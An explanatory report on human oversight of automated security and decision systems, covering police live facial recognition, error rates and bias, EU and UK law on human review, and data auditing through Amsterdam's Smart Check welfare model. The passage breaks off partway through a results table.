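# Human control of AI security and decision systems: auditing data and algorithms, reviewing outputs and preventing biased outcomes

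## What it means for people to control an automated security system

An automated security or decision system is software that flags, scores, matches or blocks people or events. Police forces use it to look for wanted people in crowds, welfare offices to mark claims as possible fraud, shops to spot people they have banned, and network defenders to disconnect suspicious laptops from office networks. Some of these systems use machine learning, which finds patterns in examples, while others follow rules written by people. The provider is the organisation that builds or supplies the system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

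Deployers usually promise that a person checks the system's results, and in many settings the law requires it. In human oversight, people monitor the system, judge its outputs and can change or stop them. The promise is hard to verify from outside, and an office can appoint a reviewer and still let every wrong output through. Review that exists on paper but changes nothing when the system is wrong is called nominal review. To distinguish it from real oversight, we need to know where in the process the reviewer sits, what they can see and what they can change.

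### One face, from watchlist to police stop

Live facial recognition uses cameras to search a passing crowd for people on a list. It is a convenient example because British police publish their procedures in detail. British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026) covers a railway pilot that began in February 2026. The College of Policing is the professional body for policing in England and Wales, and its *Terminology* (2022) defines the relevant terms.

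Officers first draw up a watchlist, a stored set of reference photographs of people they are looking for, typically several hundred to a few thousand. An officer of superintendent rank or above then decides whether to authorise the deployment. Mistakes in the watchlist can pass through every later check, so only a check of the list itself can be relied on to catch them. For example, if a court has withdrawn a warrant but nobody has removed the photograph from the list, the software can match the face correctly and an officer can confirm the match, and the police will still stop someone they have no reason to stop.

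During a deployment, the camera films people crossing a "zone of recognition". The software's face-comparison model turns each usable image into a biometric template, a numerical description of the facial features, and compares it with the templates from the watchlist. People control this step mostly in advance, by choosing and testing the model and positioning the camera well. Glare, dim light or a dense crowd can spoil a comparison, so British Transport Police's engineers record the system's calibration before the deployment and at intervals during it.

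Each comparison yields a similarity score, and someone must set the threshold at which a score triggers an alert. A lower threshold catches more of the people on the list but also flags more people who are not on it. Whoever sets the threshold therefore also determines how many alerts officers must handle and how reliable they are.

A score above the threshold raises an alert, which shows the camera image and the watchlist photograph to a trained operator or an "engagement officer". This reviewer, who checks individual outputs, considers factors the score may have missed, such as a head covering or bad light, and decides whether to approach the person in the camera image. British Transport Police do not accept an alert alone as grounds for arrest, search or detention, and the officer normally has to make further checks first. A commander can suspend or end the deployment while it is running,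 and a debrief must follow within 31 days.

When a face raises no alert, the software deletes its biometric data at once, which protects privacy but also means that no reviewer ever sees the face. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test report from Britain's measurement institute, describes a slower version of the process, retrospective search. Officers submit a still image after an event and get back a ranked list of candidates, which typically more than one officer examines. They have more time than an officer beside a live camera, who has to decide before the person walks away.

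### How accurate software can produce mostly wrong alerts

A false positive occurs when the system flags someone it should not have flagged, and a false negative occurs when it fails to flag someone it should have. The false positive rate is the number of false positives divided by the number of people the system should not flag.

A reviewer also needs to know how likely an alert is to be right. That depends heavily on the base rate, the proportion of passers-by who are on the watchlist. In an invented example, 100,000 people pass a camera and 20 of them are on the watchlist. The system catches 90% of those 20, which gives 18 true alerts and two misses. It wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 99,980, which gives about 100 false alerts, though a supplier could truthfully say that the system leaves 99.9% of innocent passers-by alone. The officers get about 118 alerts, and only 18 of them, roughly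 15%, are right.

The 0.1% limit is realistic. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) sets it as the maximum that forces should accept in most scenarios, so a force could follow national guidance and still find that more than four in five alerts were wrong. Current software can do much better. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports tests on footage of volunteers walking past cameras at real police deployments. At a threshold of 55, which some forces have used, the software identified 89% of the people on the watchlist. It wrongly flagged about 1 in 5,700 of the others when the watchlist held 18,000 faces, and about 1 in 57,000 when it held 1,800. The table applies those rates to the same imaginary crowd.

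| Rates applied to 100,000 faces, 20 of them on the watchlist | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative example: 90% caught, 0.1% wrongly flagged | 18 | about 100 | about 15% |
| National Physical Laboratory, 18,000-face watchlist | about 18 | about 18 | about 50% |
| National Physical Laboratory, 1,800-face watchlist | about 18 | about 2 | about 91% |

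If the list is cut to one-tenth of its length but still includes the same 20 people, alerts that were right about half the time become fairly dependable, with no change to the software.

Police forces report still lower error rates from the street. In the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, the London force's commissioner reports 12 false alerts in a year from more than three million faces. At one deployment in Ilford in January 2026, about 18,000 faces produced 12 alerts, all of them correct, according to the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026). In the railway pilot, over 330,000 faces produced one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), a campaign group's account of press reporting. That is a very low false positive rate,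 but 100% of the alerts were wrong because the software found nobody on the list.

It may also have missed people. False negatives are hard to count because the people the system misses have no reason to complain. To measure them, the College of Policing recommends seeding the crowd, which means that the force puts its own staff on a special watchlist, sends them past the camera and counts how often the system alerts. The College also warns forces and vendors against pursuing a high catch rate, because this may produce more false alerts than staff can handle.

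### Where unequal errors come from

An outcome is biased when errors or burdens differ systematically between groups and the system's purpose does not justify the difference. For example, a search for prisoners who escaped from a men's prison will produce alerts mostly on men, but the purpose of the search justifies that difference.

Bias can come from the data. People tend to resemble others of their own age, sex and ethnicity, so a watchlist of mostly young Black men's photographs is likely to produce more false alerts on young Black men, even if the model compares all faces equally well.

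Bias can also come from a system's design, including its threshold. With an 18,000-face watchlist, the National Physical Laboratory found no statistically significant difference in false alerts between demographic groups at a threshold of 55. At 50, with the same model and test faces, the difference was significant and the worst-affected group had a false positive rate above 1 in 1,000. The laboratory judged the system inequitable at that threshold.

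Bias can also come from the people using the system, who choose where to put the cameras and whose faces to search for, and who judge the alerts. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) imagine a racist who oversees university admissions software and overrides its output whenever it ranks people of colour highly. In this example, the human overseer introduces discrimination into a process that uses fair software. The laboratory's tests would not catch this kind of problem because they measure only the algorithm, not what operators do with its alerts.

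It is seldom possible to tell from real figures which of these is at work. The BBC, in *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, reported that eight out of ten false alerts at the Metropolitan Police involved Black people. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Ten cases are few, but how surprising the result is also depends on what share of the passers-by were Black. Chance alone would produce eight or more about one time in 18 if half of them were, but less than one time in 10,000 if a fifth were. Even a statistically significant result would not show whether the algorithm or the watchlist was to blame, and the two need quite different remedies.

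### Approving, interrupting and reviewing afterwards

Writers usually describe human control by where the person stands in relation to a "loop". In the common version, given in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a person is in the loop when they approve each decision, on the loop when they monitor and step in on exceptions, and over the loop when they set objectives and review overall results. Instead of "over the loop", the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* uses "human-in-command", which also covers the choice of when to use the system at all.

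Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, think the "human in the loop" metaphor does more harm than good. Being "in the loop" can mean being kept informed, or it can refer to a control loop, which carries instructions back to the machine. A deployer can therefore use the phrase when somebody only receives information. A more useful question, which they also raise, is whether the machine is designed to act unless someone halts it or to wait for a positive instruction.

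Requiring a person to approve each action is the strongest form of control, but also the slowest, and reviewers with heavy caseloads tend to approve actions without checking them. A person can instead supervise the system, which acts on its own unless they interrupt it, as when software isolates infected computers while an analyst watches. The analyst then needs a signal that distinguishes harmful actions from merely unusual ones. Reviewing actions afterwards can handle any number of cases, but by then the harm to the individual has happened. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends combining these methods according to the stakes, with individual approval for decisions above a certain value or about vulnerable people.

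Live facial recognition already combines these forms of control. An officer approves each stop, a commander can interrupt the deployment, and a debrief follows. However, nobody approves each scan. The software processed the faces of those 330,000 railway passengers automatically, and an officer made a judgement only when it raised an alert.

Case-by-case approval also works better for some tools than for others. An officer comparing two photographs does not need to understand how the model works, only whether the match makes sense in a context the officer knows. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, argues that this division of labour breaks down with general-purpose AI, which does the analysis itself. Checking the output properly then takes the same time and expertise that the tool was supposed to free up.

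### One case, the settings or the whole system

Types of control also differ in what they affect. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, which corrects or halts single outputs; systemic oversight, which recalibrates, retrains or redesigns the system; and compliance oversight, which enforces regulations and contracts. In a face search, the engagement officer controls the individual case, while whoever sets the threshold and approves the watchlist controls the settings. The authorising officer decides whether to use the system at all, and British Transport Police require that officer to refuse if less intrusive methods could do the job effectively.

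Good work on single cases cannot make up for a bad decision about settings. An officer who correctly dismisses every false alert spares those people a stop, but the system keeps producing false alerts. The officer also cannot tell whether they fall mainly on one group unless somebody adds them up. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) says that a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm has a design fault and should stay out of use until someone has fixed it. The checklist also provides for "stop-the-line" authority, which lets an operator who suspects a systemic fault halt the entire system without fear of reprisal.

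### When oversight is meaningful and effective

Laws and policies on this subject repeatedly use the terms "meaningful" and "effective" oversight, and the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines both. Meaningful oversight is active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions, rather than a procedural formality or a symbolic gesture. Effective oversight has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes by preventing or mitigating harm, promoting fairness and making decisions better, more reliable and more accountable. The definitions largely overlap, and Sterz and colleagues treat the words as synonyms. The EDPS's wording still sets a demanding test, because a deployer has to show that the reviewer made a difference, not just that one was present.

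Sterz and colleagues treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight, and from that they derive four conditions, all of which a reviewer must meet.

- **Causal power.** The person can really change the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work is what they call a pseudo-option, and so is an objection that the organisation ignores by default.
- **Epistemic access.** The person knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know which action would reduce it. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
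- **Self-control.** The person can choose a course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- **Fitting intentions.** The person wants to reduce the risk, and no conflicting interest gets in the way.

The EDPS adopts the list but replaces self-control with "agency", meaning that the operator must be able to override the system when appropriate. This shifts attention from the operator's state of mind to the employer, who may punish or quietly discourage overrides.

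The officer beside the camera has causal power if they can let a flagged person walk on, and epistemic access if they can see both images clearly and know how the system behaves in poor light. Self-control is harder to take for granted when alerts are rare. At a deployment in Harlesden in January 2026, the Metropolitan Police recorded two alerts in nearly five hours. The officer's intentions can also conflict, because they are expected both to find wanted people and to act as the safeguard for everyone else.

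Long quiet stretches also encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. This bias is in the reviewer's judgement, and it can do damage even where errors fall evenly on all groups. Sterz and colleagues note that it is especially likely with a reliable system, because it is then rational for the reviewer to focus on something else. Better software therefore makes the reviewer's job harder in one respect, because the rare false alert comes after a long run of correct ones.

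On their definition, a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for reducing the risk. A reviewer who lacked the power to intervene, or the information to know when to, is not responsible under this definition for an error that got through, even if they signed the form.

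## What the law requires of human oversight

A law on human oversight can require a person to be present, require that person to have power over the outcome, or require evidence that the oversight catches errors. Nominal review would satisfy only the first requirement. The main European and British rules now also require power over the outcome. Very few rules require evidence, and those that do mostly concern the software rather than the person who checks it.

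### What an overseer must be able to do under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, bans some uses of AI and applies its strictest remaining duties to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists most of the high-risk uses, including remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, as in a search of a crowd), deciding who is eligible for public benefits, credit scoring, pricing life and health insurance, recruitment, and several police and border tasks.

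The Act covers only software that infers from its input how to generate an output. Not every automated decision-making system does this, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). A fraud filter that only applies rules written by staff may therefore fall outside the Act, even if wrongly flagging someone can do serious harm.

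Article 14 contains the oversight rules, and the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives their current wording. A provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and malfunctions
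- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or halt it safely with a stop button or a similar procedure

This list covers causal power and epistemic access, two of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. It does much less to secure the other two. It requires that an overseer be able to stay aware of automation bias, but someone can know about the bias and still give in to it at the end of a long shift. The list doesn't address conflicting motives.

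Article 14 therefore requires that overseers have power, but it is less clear whether it also requires evidence that their oversight works. The word "effectively" gives a regulator some basis to ask for results, but the article sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch and does not require anyone to measure it. Technical standards could fill this gap, because the Act presumes that a system complies if it follows the official European standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had by then published only one of these standards, on quality management, so providers still had no official numerical definition of "effective" oversight.

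### Two people for each biometric match

Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The benefit of a second checker depends on how independent the two checks are. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 30% of false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 9% of false matches get past both. If the second checker just follows the first, 30% still do. Real results probably lie between these figures, since a close lookalike can fool both people. The article does not explain what "separately" involves, so a deployer who wants the full benefit should hide the first verdict from the second checker.

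EU or national lawmakers can also drop the two-person check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists real-time remote biometric identification by law enforcement in public places among the Act's prohibited practices. The Act allows narrow exceptions, but routine deployments like those in Britain would be hard to fit within them. The two-person check is therefore likely to matter most for retrospective police searches in countries that keep it, and for private users such as shops, if data protection law lets them run these systems.

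### Duties on the data and on the deployer

An overseer can do little about a system that learned from bad data. Article 10, as published on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must examine the data for biases that could harm people's safety or rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The article specifically mentions systems whose outputs influence their future inputs. For example, if software sends inspectors mainly to one district, they will find more fraud there, and the new records will appear to confirm the software's choice. If a high-risk system does not involve training a model, these duties apply only to the testing data.

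Testing for ethnic bias usually requires data on people's ethnicity, which data protection law treats as especially sensitive. A new Article 4a in the amended Act covers the use of such data. As a commentary on *Article 10* explains, developers may use it only exceptionally, when it is strictly necessary for finding and correcting bias and no other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would work.

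A police watchlist, however, is input data that the deployer chooses, not training data, so it comes under Article 26. As the European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out, deployers who control the input data must ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Only the deployer, as their employer, can give them that authority.

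Deployers must monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk, they must inform the provider or distributor and the regulator, and suspend its use. They must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them, though separate rules govern what police must disclose.

For retrospective face searches in criminal investigations, Article 26 requires police to get authorisation from a judge, or from an outside administrative authority whose decisions are binding, in advance or within 48 hours. Police do not need this authorisation when they are first identifying a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. They must record every use in the case file, and they may not take a decision with adverse legal effects on a person based solely on the system's output.

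Together these duties produce much of the material needed to check whether reviewers catch errors, but Article 26 does not require deployers to do so. It also leaves them free to organise their own resources. A manager could assign 400 cases a day to a well-trained reviewer with full authority, and a regulator who objected would have to argue that the reviewer lacked "necessary support".

### When the EU duties start

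These high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027, a date the European Parliament timeline confirms. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to a summary by the law firm White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

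Many systems already in use will have longer to comply. The European Commission explains in its draft guidelines that the Act generally applies to older high-risk systems only if their design changes significantly. Those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A welfare office that already scores its claimants with AI could run the same system for more than three years before Article 14 applies. Until then, data protection law is the main source of any right to a human decision.

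### Adding a reviewer does not make a system low-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) base classification on whether a system's intended purpose appears in Annex III. Human involvement cannot change that purpose, so providers cannot avoid the high-risk class by arguing that their software only makes suggestions and a person takes the decision. This applies whether or not the reviewer can overturn the output.

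This reading of the Act seems right to me, since human oversight is one of its requirements for high-risk systems.

 If a promise of oversight could move a system out of that class, the promise would cancel the duty to keep it.

The Act exempts systems that do only minor work within a listed use. A system qualifies if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of finished human work, detects patterns in past human decisions, or prepares for an assessment. The human's role can help to show that a task is this limited. In one of the Commission's examples, software that shows a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions is only preparatory, but software that recommends an outcome is not, because the recommendation plays a decisive role. The exemption is also unavailable to any system that profiles people, which means evaluating personal aspects such as their reliability or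 behaviour, so most fraud scores for individual claimants would not qualify.

The guidelines are not binding and are still a draft. The Commission published them on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. It plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy. No final version had appeared by early December.

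### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Organisations can still make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Safeguards must then apply, which usually include the right to have a human step in and to contest the result.

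Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. It no longer applies if a person really makes the decision, so deployers have a motive to add a reviewer who does as little as possible.

The SCHUFA case closed a loophole in the rules on automated decisions. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. After a bank refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms and argued that its customers, the lenders, made the actual decisions.

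The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) disagreed, ruling in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. An analysis on Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law blog, notes that SCHUFA undoubtedly produced its scores automatically and that Article 22 undoubtedly covers refusals of credit. The dispute was over whether a score could be a "decision". Passages in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* show that the court feared a gap in protection if only the bank's final step counted. According to *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a note by the law firm Bristows, the court also treated Article 22 as a general prohibition, which applies without anyone having to invoke it.

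The court based its decision on the fact that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases, even though a bank employee might have been present for every refusal, perhaps with formal power to lend anyway. This makes the ruling closer to a test of results than anything in Article 14, but the court did not say how often a lender must follow a score to count as relying on it "strongly".

Agreement alone is also poor evidence that review is only a formality, because careful reviewers and reviewers who never open the file will both usually agree with a score that is usually right. A deployer has to look at what reviewers do when the score is wrong to tell them apart. The ruling does not require anyone to collect that evidence, but a deployer who claims that its staff really decide would be wise to have it.

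### The British test and the recruiters who failed it

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since rewritten this part of it. Under Article 22A of the British version, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, explains the test in *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on automated recruitment. The person must be able to have real influence on the decision before it is applied, with the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Applying the output without considering whether it was appropriate does not count as meaningful involvement.

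The British test demands more than Article 14 in one respect. A provider can comply with Article 14 by making an override possible, but the British test also depends on whether the reviewer thought about the case. Designing the system does not count as reviewing a case. Managers and psychologists may have chosen the weights behind a score, but they did so long before any candidate applied.

Most employers told the ICO that their recruitment tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers reviewed the scores and selected the candidates. But the evidence the ICO saw indicated that in practice these employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions. They could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when they received many applications, and managers often seemed unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates.

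The ICO gives the example of a recruitment tool that marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone and can read every candidate's answers, but in practice concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. One hiring round can therefore contain both real and nominal review, and the candidates the tool marked down get the nominal kind. An average review time across all candidates would hide this difference.

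Employers may automate decisions openly, but they must then apply the safeguards in Article 22C, which let people learn about the decision, respond to it, obtain human intervention and contest it. An employer who wrongly claims to have human review may offer none of these, which can leave a rejected candidate worse off than if the employer had automated openly. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely.

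### Bridges and the duty to check for bias

British courts have said more about police software than about the officers who check its matches. In the leading case, *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal examined the force's use of live facial recognition. The public sector equality duty requires public bodies in Britain to consider the need to eliminate discrimination. The court found that South Wales Police had breached this duty because it had never satisfied itself, directly or through independent verification, that the software was free of unacceptable bias by race or sex.

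The court found that the force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased, but it did not find that the software was biased. The supplier had kept the training data confidential for commercial reasons, and the judges held that this did not release the force from its duty. A public-sector deployer therefore cannot rely on a supplier's assurances that nobody can check.

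Officers had always reviewed a match before anyone acted on it, but the court did not accept this as a substitute for checking the software. It reasoned that the equality duty concerns the process a public body follows, and that people also make mistakes, particularly when identifying faces. Of the rules in this section, *Bridges* comes closest to requiring evidence, but only about the algorithm. A force could satisfy the ruling without measuring how well its officers spot false matches.

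### What the Thompson judgment left open

The next major legal challenge began after live facial recognition in central London mistook Shaun Thompson, a community worker, for his brother, who was on a police watchlist. Officers stopped Thompson and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give his fingerprints, according to *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*, an account by the law firm CMS. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, took the Metropolitan Police to court.

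The police won *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026) on 21 April 2026, but the ruling concerned a written policy that the force had adopted in September 2024, after the stop. The claimants argued that the policy left officers too much discretion over where to use the cameras and whom to look for. That kind of discretion was a second reason the police lost in *Bridges*. The two judges found the London policy detailed enough on who, when and where to count as law for human rights purposes. Starkey (2026) reported the same day, in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*, that the claimants planned to appeal.

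The judgment leaves open whether the police follow the policy, whether the software is fair and whether officers check alerts properly. *Just saying…5 things the High Court in the Thompson case*, by Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues, lists questions that the judges raised but could not decide because the claimants had not formally put them in issue. Counsel had "no more than faintly asserted" a risk of racial discrimination, and nobody had challenged the laboratory tests the police relied on. The judges also noticed that some watchlists for different places were exactly the same size, which suggested that the force might have reused one list.

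The case did not cover effectiveness either. Oswald and colleagues cite evidence from the Equality and Human Rights Commission that the number of positive identifications averaged 0.06% of the size of the watchlist, or about nine people for a list of 15,000. They also point out that police delete the watchlist after each operation, so no outsider can later check how the force compiled it or whom the cameras missed. Thompson had already received a settlement from the force. Officers were present when he was stopped and had the power to let him walk on, and his case shows how little a ruling on a policy can reveal about the failure of that check.

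Oswald and colleagues want an independent regulator that can intervene in practice as well as review policies. The government has now promised something similar. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on 4 November, announced plans for a statutory framework for how police and other public bodies use facial recognition and similar technologies. A new independent body would take over and expand the work of existing overseers, with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. The government also intends to make the rules for police and private companies more consistent. These are high-level proposals, and their effect will depend largely on whether the new body's standards cover the performance of the officers as well as the software.

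### Narrower rules in the United States

American rules tend to cover particular users or technologies. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which gave federal agencies a year to introduce minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on people. Agencies must test such systems before use, monitor them, train their operators and provide human oversight, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system.

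In 2020, Washington State passed a law on government use of facial recognition. When an agency uses the technology for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, those decisions must be open to "meaningful human review" by trained people with authority to change them. The agency must also test the software under operational conditions before deploying it, but the law does not require an equivalent test of the reviewers.

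## Auditing the data: training records, watchlists and live inputs

Testing the software reveals little if nobody has checked the data it uses. Training data is the set of past examples a machine-learning model learns from. The system compares new cases with reference data, such as a police watchlist. Live inputs are the new cases, such as faces in a crowd or incoming benefit applications.

Each kind fails differently. Bad training data builds old mistakes into the model, where they can affect every case until someone retrains it. A bad watchlist entry mostly harms one person, and staff can correct it in minutes if they find it. Live inputs can change after testing, or staff can choose them unfairly, while the model and the watchlist stay the same. An auditor therefore has to go through these steps for each kind of data separately:

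1. List every source and everyone who can change it.
2. Find out how people made the labels, the "right answers" attached to past cases.
3. Compare each group's share of the data with its share of the people the system will meet.
4. Search for proxies, which are data fields that stand in for a protected trait, as a postcode can for ethnicity.
5. Test for missing, stale and altered records.

Amsterdam did much of this work for Smart Check, a model that scored welfare applications to decide which ones to investigate. The city still abandoned the model after a live pilot in 2023.

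### Who can change the records

*Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the model on the Dutch government's Algorithm Register website, lists two data sources. The national population register supplied addresses and housing details, and the city's income department supplied details of income, assets and earlier benefits. The entry does not list who could edit those records. An auditor would also need to know this, because a clerk who can change an applicant's address history may be able to change their score.

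The auditor should also trace how each record reaches the model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends an auditable chain from the source data to the final action and its effects. With such a chain, someone who discovers a wrong decision can find the faulty record behind it and everyone else that record affected.

Editing rights matter especially for watchlists because a single entry can get someone thrown out of a shop. Facewatch, which supplies facial recognition to British retailers, sends them more than 500,000 alerts a year. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* reports that a former security guard claimed shop staff can "maliciously" add people to the list and said he knew of 10 to 15 examples. A Facewatch director replied that the system has strict rules and built-in safeguards against misuse. An auditor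 can test both claims by drawing a random sample of entries and asking for the evidence behind each one.

A watchlist entry is also a label, because somebody has decided that the person listed is a thief. In April 2025, staff at a B&M shop in Cardiff told Byron Long, aged 66, that he was barred for stealing £75 of goods on an earlier visit. According to SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026), CCTV confirmed that he had paid for his only item on that visit, a £7 packet of cat treats. Better face-matching software would not have helped him, because the accusation was wrong.

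### Labels and the feedback loop

Smart Check was trained on 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished MIT Technology Review article. Each case carried a label for whether the application had been worth investigating. The city admitted that this labelling was open to subjective interpretation, according to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* by Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism group that analysed the model with the city's cooperation.

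If caseworkers had judged foreigners' mistakes more harshly, the model would have learned that foreigners were riskier. Auditors can check for this by having two people independently label the same sample of old files, with names and nationalities removed. Frequent disagreement would mean that the labels partly depend on who handled the case.

The cases also differed from the applications the model would assess. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. This happens easily when an office trains a model on its investigation files, because those files leave out most of the people nobody suspected.

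The same gap in the records can create the kind of feedback loop mentioned in the AI Act's data rules, in which past enforcement determines who is recorded and therefore who is flagged next. Suppose two districts each have 10,000 claimants, and 5% of claims in each contain a serious error. Investigators check 2,000 claims in the first district and 500 in the second, so they find about 100 errors in the first and 25 in the second. A model trained on the number of known errors will rate the first district four times as risky. If the office divides next year's 2,500 checks in that proportion, it will again find about 100 errors in the first district and 25 in the second, and the model will appear to have been right.

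Dividing the errors by the number of checks would give a rate of 5% in both districts. These rates are comparable only if investigators chose similar cases in each district, rather than the most suspicious claims in one and ordinary claims in the other. Checking a small random sample of all claims, whatever their score, is more dependable. However, the sample would include people whom nobody had reason to suspect, and Amsterdam's investigators could demand their bank statements and visit their homes. Checking only the paperwork would be fairer to them but would miss some errors.

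### Proxies, and why auditors need protected traits

Location is a common proxy. Van der Sangen's *Study on fair algorithms for policy-making* describes protests after a large Dutch municipality used algorithms to look for welfare fraud in neighbourhoods with relatively many migrants. Amsterdam excluded postcodes, nationality, gender and age from its Smart Check model, which used 15 other fields, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses.

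Lighthouse found that the first version of the model flagged 53% of non-Dutch applicants and 35% of Dutch ones, although it had no nationality field. The difference must have come through the 15 fields it did have, possibly in combination. Address history and assets, for example, might each be weakly related to nationality but reveal it fairly well together.

An auditor can search for such combinations by trying to predict the protected trait from the fields the model uses. If the prediction is much better than chance, the fields can act as a proxy for the trait, and the auditor has to decide whether using each field is justified. Removing assets from a welfare model, for instance, might reduce its dependence on nationality, but assets also help determine who is entitled to benefits.

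None of this is possible unless the auditor knows the nationality of the people in the data. Comparing group shares also requires recorded traits, because an auditor cannot count the women in a dataset that does not record sex. Deleting protected traits from the data can therefore hide bias without removing it.

Keeping records that link names to ethnicity raises a strong privacy objection. The records can leak, or another department can use them for a purpose that the people in them never agreed to. Welfare applicants cannot easily refuse to provide the information, since they need the money. The AI Act's strict limits on using such data for bias checks reflect this concern.

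Auditors can reduce the risk by keeping the traits away from the people who run the system. Lighthouse designed its own tests, and Amsterdam ran them on the real records and returned only totals for each group. This protected the applicants, but Lighthouse had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. A national statistics office could host the tests more independently. Van der Sangen describes an earlier fairness study for Amsterdam that used databases held by Statistics Netherlands. Whoever runs the tests should withhold very small totals, because a count for a group of three people can reveal something about each of them.

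### What happened when Amsterdam corrected its data

Before the pilot, Amsterdam ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had investigators re-examine the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city measured the share of all applicants in each group whom the model had wrongly flagged. It also measured the share wrongly flagged by its own caseworkers, a benchmark that many deployers never collect.

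The first model did badly on nationality, so the city reweighted the training data, making some past cases count for more than others. In an invented example, 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western applicants have the label "investigation worthy". The developers multiply each of the 60 by 0.83 and each of the 40 by 1.25, so that the labelled cases in each group count as about 50. They adjust the remaining cases in the opposite direction. Nationality then no longer predicts the label, so fields that reveal it are less useful to the model.

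The correction worked when the city tested it, but a bias in the opposite direction appeared during the pilot. The table combines results from Lighthouse and the Pulitzer Center.

| Who or what chose the cases | Wrongful flags by nationality | Wrongful flags by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | More likely for Dutch applicants | More likely for women |
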